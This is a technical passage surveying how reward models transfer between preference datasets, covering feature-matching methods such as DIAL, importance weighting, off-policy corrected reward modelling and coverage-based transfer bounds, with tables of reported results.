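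A shared rule is not enough unless it also changes gradually. In the example, a single rule can account for all the labels because no source response has the same position as a target response, but that rule has to reverse a preference when both responses move by 0.05. Real preferences can change almost as abruptly, since adding the word "not" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

The proof also assumes that the collection of single responses determines how they are paired. Suppose four responses to one prompt have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and annotators always prefer the higher one. If the source pairs are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, the source error is 0.16. If the target pairs are 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, the target error is 0.27. The responses are the same, so W₁ is 0 and the theorem fails again, this time without any labelling shift. Preference datasets do differ in how they pair responses,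 as the full and shortened versions of UltraFeedback do.

### What the experiments found

DIAL outperformed ordinary training with source labels in all five main tests. The table gives averages. The essay test measures the rank correlation between the model's scores and human grades, and the other tests measure accuracy.

| Source → target | Source-trained | DIAL | Target-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
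| English → Korean, Thai or Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal → ordinary Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled pairs → full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Short arguments → long student essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |
| Odd one out, between kinds of food | 31.8% | 55.9% | – |

In the translation test, which used questions from three Reddit forums in SHP, DIAL closed the whole target gap, but the conditions were ideal. The target was a machine translation of the source posts with the same votes, so the labelling rule stayed the same and every source response had a close counterpart in the target. The test on Reddit posts was similar. A language model created the source by rewriting the originals in formal English, and DIAL closed a little over half of the gap.

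DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap for the essays, where the source texts had 10 to 100 words and the targets 200 to 600. Two simpler methods did just as well. One also trained the model to reproduce the preferred source responses and reached 0.562. The other trained it to predict the next word of the target texts and reached 0.558. The essay test is the most like a move between real preference datasets, because its source and target texts come from separate collections with their own human scores.

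In the odd-one-out task, the model is given four foods of one kind and one of another, and has to pick the one that doesn't fit. Guessing is right 20% of the time. A model trained on lists of desserts can learn the rule "not a dessert", which works on the source but fails on lists of vegetables. DIAL raised accuracy in all 20 transfers between five kinds of food. Accuracy on vegetables after training on desserts, for example, rose from 23.4% to 48.9%.

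Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL while a language model was learning from a reward model. As the language model changes, its responses drift away from those in the reward model's training data, so Wu and Choudhury treated the newest responses as an unlabelled target and adapted the reward model after every pass through the prompts. On borderline safety questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the language model improved faster and did better on held-out questions.

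### Do the gains show that distance predicts transfer?

The gains show that changing the features can help, but they don't show that distance predicts how well a given pair of datasets will transfer. Wu and Choudhury don't report a Wasserstein distance for each pair, so readers can't compare the distances with the losses.

The safety test is evidence against a simple link between distance and transfer. Its ten labelled source pairs came from the same dataset as the target, so the true distance between the two distributions was zero. The source-trained model was still 15 points less accurate than the target-trained one, because it had only ten labels. DIAL probably helped by using the unlabelled responses to find the natural boundary between good and bad responses.

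DIAL exposes the model to target text as well as matching features, so the exposure might explain the results of the remaining tests. *GRAM* (2025) describes a reward model trained without feature matching. Its accuracy on summaries was 74.7% when its unlabelled pretraining data included that kind of text and 67.4% when the data didn't. But exposure alone doesn't explain the translation results, where training the model to predict the next word of the target texts gave an average accuracy of 61.7%, slightly below that of the source-trained model.

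A Wasserstein distance between features would also be hard to compare across models because it has no fixed scale. If training halves every feature and doubles the reward head's weights, the scores stay the same. W₁ halves and K doubles, so the bound doesn't change either. A low W₁ estimate from the critic may therefore mean only that the features have shrunk.

The odd-one-out results give distance more support. The source-trained models transferred best between fruits and vegetables, arguably the most similar categories, with accuracies of 64.9% and 70.8% in the two directions. Accuracy was also similar in both directions for most other pairs. A symmetric distance, which assigns one number to each pair of categories, could explain at most 90% of the variation in accuracy across the 20 transfers, or 74% without fruits and vegetables. If the two directions were unrelated, it could still explain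 about 47% by chance. For the twelve Llama target gaps from Le and colleagues, the maximum was 43%, and chance alone would give about 45%. So distance may predict transfer well when the rule is constant and only the subject changes, but there is no sign of this across the six real preference datasets.

### How matching can raise the target error

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that matching features can destroy a good solution. In their example, source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have label 1. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" labels every point in both datasets correctly, so λ is 0.

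Shifting the source points up by 1 and the target points down by 1 spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so any distance between the two distributions is zero. But the upper half has the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and the lower half has the reverse. Any classifier that is right about a position in one dataset is therefore wrong about it in the other, so its two errors add up to 100%. Matching has raised λ from 0 to 1, and any further reduction in source error increases the target error.

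*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example much like the earlier one in which the correct response is always the shorter one in the source and the longer one in the target. Matching features doesn't help there. If there are only two lengths, features that record only whether a response is correct match perfectly, and so do features that record only whether it is short, because half the responses in each dataset are correct and half are short. Neither the critic nor the source loss shows which features will work on the target.

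Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that DIAL could fail in this way. If each source list contains four fruits and a vegetable, and each target list contains four vegetables and a fruit, DIAL could align the features and still learn to pick whatever is "not a fruit". That rule finds the odd item in every source list but fails on every target list. They suggest using more varied target data, which would make it harder for DIAL to match the features while learning such a rule. Their own test lists had this variety, since the odd item could come from any of the other four kinds of food.

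Zhao and colleagues also give an upper bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. They conclude that matching is enough when the rule stays the same and the source error is low. This also requires the hypothesis class to contain the labelling rule, because the divergence limits only disagreements between members of the class. Otherwise, matching can fail completely, as in the earlier example of alternating points on a line.

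Their other theorem sets a minimum for the sum of the source and target errors when the features match. The minimum depends on how much the label proportions differ between datasets. When preference pairs are in random order, the first response is preferred half the time in every dataset, so the minimum is zero and the theorem doesn't constrain the error. Reward models can still have the problem in the example, where the label proportions are also equal.

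Zhao and colleagues tested the effect on images of handwritten and printed digits, with a classifier in place of a critic. The datasets contain the digits in different proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. A developer without target labels would have seen only the rising source accuracy and wouldn't have known when to stop training.

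### Other invariant reward models

Some newer methods try to remove irrelevant features without using any target text. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) groups responses by an attribute such as length and trains the model to have similar features in every group, so a developer must name the irrelevant attribute in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the model's features into two parts. The reward head receives only the first part, and adversarial training removes information about preferences from the second.

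For reward models trained on HH-RLHF, one method raised average accuracy on four other datasets from 59.7% to 62.3%, but accuracy on one of them, SHP, stayed at about 54%. The method also raised accuracy on HH-RLHF itself, from 70.6% to 72.3%. The average drop in accuracy from HH-RLHF to the other datasets therefore shrank only from 10.9 points to 10.0, and much of the gain may come from a better reward model overall.

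On PKU-SafeRLHF, Yang and colleagues' ordinary reward model, trained on both parts of HH-RLHF, scored 57.8%, while Le and colleagues' Llama model, trained on only the harmless part, scored 92.6%. The base models and training data differ, but a gap of 35 points may well mean that the two groups used different labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, which feature matching could not correct.

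Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, varied how much information the training data contain about unfamiliar combinations of prompt and objective. They used a version of HH-RLHF with synthetic labels added, so that every pair has labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reward model has a separate output for each objective. In the adversarial version, a second network predicts the objective from the features, and training changes the features to make that prediction fail. The table shows accuracy on pairs whose prompt and objective are mismatched, such as those with prompts from the harmless part of the dataset judged for helpfulness.

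| Training pairs whose objective matches the prompt | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Adversarial training helped most when mismatched pairs made up 10% or 20% of the training data. It made no difference when training included no mismatched pairs, and accuracy was then close to chance on mismatched pairs but 68.4% on matched pairs.

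## Can importance weighting correct or predict the drop?

If the source and target datasets follow the same labelling rule, importance weighting can in principle predict a reward model's accuracy on the target without target labels. But the weights can vary so much between long texts that 100,000 source pairs may give a worse estimate of that accuracy than a few hundred labelled target pairs would.

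Importance weighting gives each source pair a weight equal to its density ratio, which is how many times as likely the pair is under the target distribution as under the source distribution. Source pairs that resemble the target therefore count for more.

### From a source average to a target average

Let p_S(z) and p_T(z) be the probabilities of a pair z in the source and the target, let w(z) = p_T(z) / p_S(z) be its density ratio, and let ℓ(z) be the model's expected error on it. Then

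average of ℓ on the target = Σ p_T(z) · ℓ(z) = Σ p_S(z) · w(z) · ℓ(z) = average of w · ℓ on the source

The middle step multiplies and divides each term by p_S(z). It works under two conditions:

1. The labelling rule must be the same in both datasets, because ℓ(z) depends on which response annotators prefer.
2. The source must give some probability to every pair that can occur in the target. Otherwise p_S(z) is zero for some target pairs, and no weight can make up for the missing data.

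These conditions exclude the cases where the earlier bounds needed target labels. In the examples behind the impossibility theorems, the source and target had no pairs in common. PKU-SafeRLHF's two sets of labels follow different rules, but every importance weight between them is 1, so weighting would predict no loss of accuracy.

A developer can use the identity to forecast accuracy, by weighting held-out source pairs, or to correct the model, by weighting the training loss. Shimodaira (2000) proposed the correction in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. With plenty of data, ordinary training will find the true rule if the model class contains it, so the correction helps only if no model in the class fits the true rule everywhere. Weighting can then shift the unavoidable mistakes to pairs that are rare in the target.

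Suppose that a reward model is less accurate on long responses, which are more common in the target:

| Pairs | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short responses | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 80% |
| Long responses | 20% | 80% | 4 | 60% |

The model's source accuracy is 76%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 80% + 0.2 × 4 × 60% = 64%, which equals the model's accuracy on the target. Weighting therefore predicts the size of the drop, 12 points, whereas the bounds gave only an upper limit.

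The same algebra shows what the drop depends on. Let c be 1 when the model orders a pair correctly and 0 when it doesn't. The average weight is always 1, so

accuracy drop = average of c − average of w · c = −covariance of w and c

with all averages taken over the source. Under input shift, then, a model loses accuracy if it makes more mistakes on source pairs that resemble the target. How much the weights vary is a measure of distance between the datasets, and it only limits the drop. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so for a model with source accuracy a,

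accuracy drop ≤ √((M − 1) · a · (1 − a))

where M is the average of w² on the source, known as the second moment of the weights. In the example M is 3.25 and the limit is 64 points, although the drop is only 12. For the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, with its home accuracy of 79.3%, the limit would allow a fall to chance once M passed about 1.5. This bound has no λ, but it becomes vacuous after a very small shift.

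### Effective sample size

Large weights also make the forecast noisy, because a few source pairs then determine most of the average. The effective sample size is the number of unweighted examples that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones. For n source pairs it is roughly n / M, so the 1,000 source pairs in the example have an effective sample size of about 308. Matching the precision of 400 labelled target pairs would take 1,300 source pairs, which is still worthwhile if the source labels are free.

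Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved a guarantee that depends on the same quantity. For a fixed model, m source examples and a largest possible weight W, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ weighted source error + 2W · log(1/δ) / (3m) + √(2M · log(1/δ) / m)

If a developer chooses the model from a finite class after seeing the data, log(1/δ) increases by the logarithm of the number of models in the class. With 10,000 source pairs in the example and δ = 5%, the two extra terms add up to about 4.5 points. The bound therefore guarantees a target error of at most about 40.5%, compared with a true error of 36%. No divergence-based bound came that close for the real datasets with large drops, but the weights in this example are small and known exactly.

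Cortes and colleagues also show that some dependence on M is unavoidable when the class contains a model that is always wrong. In that case, there is a small but fixed probability that the weighted error of some model in the class will be off by at least √((M − 1) / 4m). For weights with no upper limit, they prove a guarantee that needs only a finite second moment, but it tightens more slowly as the data grow.

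They illustrate the problem with points in a plane, where source and target are each two bell-shaped clusters. When the source clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target clusters, weighted training succeeded fairly quickly. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. The second moment of the weights is finite only if the source clusters are more than about 0.71 times as wide. With narrower clusters, a few source points far from the centre get very large weights and determine which model looks best.

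A common remedy is to cap the weights. In the experiment with the wider source clusters, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Replacing each weight with the average weight of similarly weighted examples worked better. Cortes and colleagues expect capping to help less when the large weights are real rather than estimation errors.

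### Long texts make the weights explode

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so the probability of the response is a product of token probabilities, and the density ratio between two models is a product of the ratios at each token. If those ratios are independent and have the same distribution, the second moment of the whole sequence's ratio is the second moment for one step raised to the power of the number of steps (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*).

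Suppose two text generators differ by 0.05 nats per token in order-2 Rényi divergence. This divergence is the natural logarithm of the second moment, so the second moment for one token is e^0.05, or about 1.05. The difference is small, about what we would get if the source generator chose between two words with probabilities of 50% and 50%, and the target generator chose between them with probabilities of 61% and 39%.

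Across 200 tokens, the divergence adds up to 10 nats, so the second moment of the importance weights is e^10, or about 22,000. 100,000 responses from the source generator are then equivalent to about 4.5 responses from the target generator.

A preference pair contains two responses, so its weight is the product of two ratios. If both responses come independently from the same generator, the second moment is squared, to about 485 million. The 100,000 source pairs then have an effective sample size of 0.0002 target pairs. An effective size below 1 means that the source sample almost certainly contains none of the pairs that matter most for the target average. A developer may not notice this, because an estimate of M from the observed weights will also miss the huge ones.

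The next table applies the same difference of 0.05 nats per token to four of the training sets Le and colleagues used. It assumes both responses in every pair have the average length of that dataset's preferred responses.

| Source | Tokens per response | Training pairs | Second moment for a pair | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic harmless | 38 | 42,254 | 45 | 945 |
| Anthropic helpful | 56 | 115,396 | 270 | 427 |
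| UltraFeedback | 275 | 53,748 | 9 × 10¹¹ | below 1 |
| HelpSteer3 | 389 | 17,708 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | below 1 |

These numbers are illustrative because the real difference per token is unknown. The prompts also differ, which would increase the second moment further. But even the modest difference assumed here leaves no usable data from the two datasets with long responses.

However, a huge second moment doesn't imply a large drop. In the earlier example, where every target response ends with a polite sentence, the density ratio doesn't exist, yet accuracy stays the same. A reward model has to learn which differences in score people care about, not how probable each text is, so it can transfer well under conditions weaker than a bounded density ratio.

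### Do neural networks ignore the weights?

Weighting the training loss may also fail because its effect can fade as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights changed how often the networks classified images as dogs early in training, but this effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

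Earlier theory about linear models suggests an explanation. If such a model can classify every training example correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its outputs. The examples closest to the boundary then dominate the loss, and training moves the boundary as far from them as possible. The boundary's final position depends on where the examples lie, so multiplying an example's loss by 10 doesn't change it.

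L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, restored some of importance weighting's effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, while down-weighting them did not, so a developer worried about the weights losing their effect could sample source pairs in proportion to their weights and train only on the sample.

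Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later formally explained the fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), theory suggests that weights can still improve generalisation when training stops after a finite number of steps. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats the image experiment and again finds an early effect that fades.

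For reward models, the weights losing their effect during training is probably a smaller problem than their variance. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to lose their effect, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Reward models often get only one or a few passes, and noisy preference labels are hard to fit perfectly in that time. The problem is even less of a concern when a developer trains only a final linear layer on a frozen language model and has many more preference pairs than trained parameters, because such a model usually can't fit all the labels.

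### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the most direct use of density ratios for reward models. Its method, OCRM, addresses the shift during RLHF, when a language model's responses drift away from the labelled ones it wrote at the start. The reward model's scores can then keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse.

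OCRM retrains the reward model on the old labelled pairs, weighted to resemble pairs that the language model would write now. If π₁ is the original language model and π is the current one, the weight of a pair with prompt x and responses A and B is

w = [π(A | x) · π(B | x)] / [π₁(A | x) · π₁(B | x)]

The prompt probabilities cancel because the prompts come from the same collection, and the label probabilities cancel because the labelling rule is the same. A language model can calculate the probability of any response, so nothing has to be estimated. It also gives every response some probability, which satisfies the second condition of the identity.

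Ackermann and colleagues prove that, as the number of pairs grows, the weighted reward model approaches the best model in its class for the current responses. Their bound on its excess loss is proportional to the largest weight, so it has the same problem with long texts as Cortes and colleagues' bound.

They therefore shrink the weights in two ways. First, they replace the original model's probability in the denominator with 90% of that probability plus 10% of the current model's, so that no ratio can exceed 10. Then they raise the ratio to the power of 0.001, which limits the weight to 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that is e^100 times less likely under the current model than under the original still gets a weight of about 0.90.

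This removes nearly all of the variance, but also nearly all of the correction. Ignoring the cap, raising the weights to the power of 0.001 moves the target only a thousandth of the way from the old distribution to the new one, measured in log probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues describe the result as close to the average ratio per token for responses of 106 tokens. For a single response, that average would use an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, which is several times larger than the 0.001 they chose.

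The OCRM experiments used summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR task) and short chatbot requests from the AlpacaFarm dataset. A large reward model from the Skywork series, rather than human annotators, labelled 278,496 pairs and judged the final responses. The table shows how often the Skywork model preferred the trained model's response to the reference response in the dataset.

| Task and model | Before | DPO | WPO | PPO | RLP-SPG | OCRM, 2 rounds | OCRM, 3 rounds |
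|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | – | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | – | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 23.6% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
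| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

PPO here is standard reinforcement learning with one fixed reward model (the 6.9B model used a variant called GRPO). DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, and WPO adds weights based on the current model's probabilities, without dividing by those of the original model. RLP-SPG retrains the reward model on new responses with artificial labels. OCRM did best in every row, and its lead over PPO was largest for summaries. The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs.

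OCRM did similarly well when GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and the final judgments. PPO's win rate was 57.0%, while OCRM's was 62.9% after two rounds and 70.4% after three. Three rounds of OCRM took 653 minutes, about 19% longer than PPO's 549.

The weights may have little to do with OCRM's good results. PPO normally penalises a language model for moving away from its starting point. OCRM resets that starting point to the current model at each round, which lets the model move further. In a separate set of single runs with Pythia 1B, PPO reached 59.6%. Adding only the resets raised this to 67.5%, and full OCRM with two rounds reached 68.6%. The final gain of 1.1 points is smaller than the standard deviation of OCRM's results in the three-run experiment, which was 2.9 points.

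OCRM with three rounds reached 71.7%, but Ackermann and colleagues didn't compare it with a reward model retrained with equal weights, so the gain could come from retraining from scratch. Stronger weights didn't clearly help. Without the mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%.

The best evidence for importance weighting comes from a toy problem in which an action is a point in a square and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. Ackermann and colleagues used the weights unchanged in this problem. Ordinary PPO got stuck as the reward model became inaccurate near the current actions, while weighting made the reward model more accurate there and led to a nearly optimal policy in three rounds. This is the case where theory predicts that weighting will help, because a network that small can't fit the reward everywhere and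 an action has two coordinates instead of a hundred tokens.

Importance weighting is much harder to apply to public preference datasets. Their prompts come from different people and projects, so the probability of the prompt doesn't cancel, and nobody knows how likely a crowdworker was to ask a particular question. The probabilities of the responses are no easier to find, because many datasets mix the outputs of several models, people wrote the responses in SHP, and an earlier reward model selected many of Anthropic's. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that OCRM needs the probability of every training response under the model that wrote it. They also used a single judge, which kept the labelling rule fixed, whereas the rule often differs between real datasets.

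### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

When the probabilities are unknown, a developer can estimate their ratio from samples. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, argued for estimating it directly instead of estimating two densities and dividing one by the other. One way to do that is to train a classifier to tell source from target, as for the proxy A-distance. If it sees equally many examples of each and gives pair z a probability q(z) of coming from the target, then

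w(z) = q(z) / (1 − q(z))

A pair with q = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. If the samples differ in size, the weight has to be multiplied by the number of source examples divided by the number of target examples. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) uses this method with logistic regression, a simple classifier chosen to keep the variance low. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) lists several alternatives and recommends estimating the ratio on separate data from the data being weighted, to reduce overfitting.

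The classifier's error rate gives a lower bound on the second moment of the weights, which limits how useful the source data can be. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of the pairs from each dataset. The region it assigns to the target then contains 5% of source pairs and 95% of target pairs, so the average weight of source pairs there is 19. The second moment is therefore at least 0.05 × 19², or about 18. It is at least 98 if the error rate is 1%, and at least 998 if the error rate is 0.1%.

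If HelpSteer3's test set of 915 pairs were the source for a forecast, and a classifier could separate it from the target with an error of 1%, its effective size would be at most about nine pairs. The predicted accuracy would have a standard error of roughly 14 points, which is close to the largest target gap that Le and colleagues measured. Nine labelled target pairs would give an equally precise estimate. A classifier that made no errors would give every source pair a weight near zero.

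Statisticians have several ways to stabilise such estimates, but each has a drawback. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a mixture in the denominator, as Ackermann and colleagues do, because estimated ratios can become very large where source data are scarce. The resulting weights no longer describe the target exactly. Capping the weights has the same drawback, and *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation* notes that it doesn't create the missing overlap. Telescoping estimators, which *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes, split a large gap between distributions into smaller steps. This may make the estimated ratio more accurate, but it doesn't reduce the variance of the true weights.

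A developer could instead weight by a few features, such as topic and response length. These weights vary much less than weights based on whole texts. The forecast is then correct only if the model is equally accurate on source and target pairs with the same features, which nobody can check without target labels. For example, a long answer in Anthropic's data would have to be as easy to judge as an equally long answer in HelpSteer3, and the annotators would have to judge both in the same way.

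### Weights learned from target labels

Published attempts to reweight one preference dataset towards another are rare, and the closest one doesn't use density ratios. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn source-pair weights that make a reward model do well on labelled pairs from the target. They train the model on the source, calculate how the target loss would change if each source pair had counted slightly more, adjust the weights and repeat.

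The source data were 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena. The target was a set of maths, science and coding pairs, taken partly from HelpSteer3. Its labels came from hired specialists or checks of mathematical correctness, so both the texts and the labelling rule differed from the source. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on unweighted votes had a loss of 0.663 on held-out target pairs, hardly better than the 0.693 of a model that gives both responses equal scores. Training on the votes with learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557.

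The result shows that a source dataset can contain much more useful information than ordinary training extracts, but it doesn't show that weighting by density ratios would extract it. The method's weights depend on target labels, so unlike a density ratio calculated from text alone, they can reduce the influence of votes that conflict with the specialists' rule. The method also used 6,796 labelled target pairs, many times more than a developer needs to measure the accuracy of an existing reward model.

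Weights learned on the small model also improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over the data. So weighting can affect large networks when training is short, as Byrd and Lipton's experiments suggest.

Driss and colleagues also compared ways of using a fixed number of target pairs, starting from about 33,000 Arena votes. For every number of pairs they tried, using 250 to learn weights and adding the rest to the training data gave a lower loss than training on all of them.

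## Does coverage of the target comparisons predict transfer?

Coverage predicts transfer only roughly. The main evidence from real preference datasets comes from *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026). They trained reward models on four datasets and tested them all on one target. The two training datasets with the best coverage of the target gave the two highest accuracies, but the one with the best coverage came second.

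A source covers a target if its labelled pairs determine the score differences that matter in the target. Unlike most distances, coverage is asymmetric, so one dataset can cover another without being covered by it. In an example from *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020), the source points fill a square and the target points lie on a line across its middle. A model trained on the square also learns about the line, but a model trained on the line gets no information about the rest of the square. Coverage might explain results that a symmetric distance can't, such as why transfer from RAIL to PKU-SafeRLHF is much better than transfer in the other direction.

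### How comparisons pin down a reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study reward models that train only a final linear layer. A frozen language model turns a prompt and response into d features, φ(x, y), and the score is θ · φ(x, y) for some list of weights θ. When the model compares two responses, only their feature difference, v = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B), affects the result. A matrix can therefore summarise what the source compares:

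Σ_S = average of v vᵀ over the source pairs

For any direction in feature space, this matrix gives the average squared difference between paired responses along that direction. Let θ\* be the true weights and θ̂ the weights learned from n source pairs. If Σ_S is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ Σ_S (θ̂ − θ\*)) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

C is an unspecified constant, and γ gets smaller as the range of possible scores grows. The left side is the typical error in the score differences of source pairs. For a target pair with feature difference v, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

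error in the score difference ≤ √(vᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ v) × the right side above

The factor √(vᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ v) measures coverage. It is smaller when source responses more often differ in the way that the two target responses do.

Suppose the true reward is 0.5 × correctness + 0.2 × length. In a dataset called Narrow, the two responses in each pair always differ by 1 unit of correctness and 0.1 units of length. In another, Broad, they differ by 1 unit of each. The more correct response is the longer one in half the pairs of both datasets, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The table shows the expected results of training on 400 pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model orders as the true reward does.

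| Trained on | Standard error, correctness weight | Standard error, length weight | Accuracy on Narrow | Accuracy on Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.10 | 1.03 | 100% | 68% |
| Broad | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% | 99% |

The model trained on Narrow often learns a length weight that outweighs correctness. This doesn't reduce accuracy on Narrow, where lengths hardly differ, but it reverses the ranking of half the pairs in Broad. Because Narrow's length differences are a tenth as large as Broad's, each pair carries a hundredth as much information about length. Training on 40,000 Narrow pairs would bring accuracy on Broad above 99%, but no number of pairs would be enough if Narrow's responses had equal lengths.

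No pair belongs to both datasets, so importance weighting is impossible in either direction, yet Broad transfers perfectly to Narrow.

The source data must cover the target comparisons, and covering the individual responses isn't enough. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides information about the second weight but none about the first, because the first feature is the same in both responses and cancels. They also consider the case where every response has its own score. If the responses fall into two groups and no source comparison pairs a response from one group with a response from the other, the data can't determine which group should score higher, even if the source contains every response in the target.

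The same matrix can help flag individual responses that the source covers badly. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty. One of them assigns a response with features z an uncertainty of √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is the sum of v vᵀ over the training pairs plus a small constant on the diagonal. Because this method scores each response separately, it would assign high uncertainty to both responses in Zhu and colleagues' example, even though the data are enough to determine which is better. In tests on RewardBench, it had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, but not when the training data came from UltraFeedback.

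Coverage also depends on the features. Le and colleagues trained linear layers on the same HelpSteer3 pairs and labels, using frozen features from different reward models. Accuracy on Anthropic's helpful pairs was 4.9 points higher with features from an anchored model than with features from a model trained on weak labels without anchoring.

### Average coverage and the transfer exponent

The guarantee for a single pair doesn't give the loss over a whole target dataset. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that under input shift the extra target loss of a source-trained model is at most proportional to

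Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information a typical source or target example provides about the weights. For a linear reward with small score differences, I_S is roughly proportional to Σ_S, and I_T to Σ_T, the corresponding matrix for the target. The trace is then about 1/1 + 1/0.01 = 101 from Narrow to Broad, 1.01 from Broad to Narrow, and 2 when the source and target are the same.

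If the model class contains the true rule, no other training method, including importance weighting, can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. However, the theorem applies only above a minimum sample size. In Ge and colleagues' logistic regression example, this minimum grows with the fourth power of the number of features. For 4,096 features, it is more than 280 trillion examples, although they say the threshold may not be tight.

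Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, describe coverage for classifiers in general. Call a model's excess error the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best model in the class. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which some constant C satisfies, for every model in the class,

(target excess error)^ρ ≤ C × source excess error

If C is 1 and the source excess error is 1%, the target excess error is at most 1% for ρ = 1, 10% for ρ = 2 and 22% for ρ = 3. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets the exponent in terms of effective sample size, with n source examples about as useful as n^(1/ρ) target examples. At ρ = 2, 100,000 source pairs would be equivalent to about 316 target pairs.

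The exponent can differ between the two directions of transfer. In one of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples, each model is a cut-off on a line. Target points are evenly spread, but source points become rarer near the true cut-off on one side. If their density there is proportional to the distance from the cut-off, the exponent is 2 from source to target and 1 in reverse. A preference dataset of clear-cut pairs could have the same problem, since it would contain few of the close decisions that an ordinary dataset requires.

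*Help Me Help You* (2024) points out that a bounded density ratio guarantees a transfer exponent of 1, but the exponent can also be 1 when source and target have no examples in common. It can also be below 1, which means source data are more useful than target data. Hanneke and Kpotufe mention cleaner source labels as one possible reason, and this explanation may apply to transfer from RAIL to PKU-SafeRLHF.

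Calculating the exponent requires target labels, but Hanneke and Kpotufe propose a check that needs only unlabelled target examples. It measures how much the best source model's predictions on the target differ from those of every other model that fits the source labels about as well. If the predictions hardly differ, the source data is sufficient. The check assumes that the best source model is also the best target model, so it can fail under labelling shift. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as theoretical, and searching through all such models would be infeasible for a large neural network.

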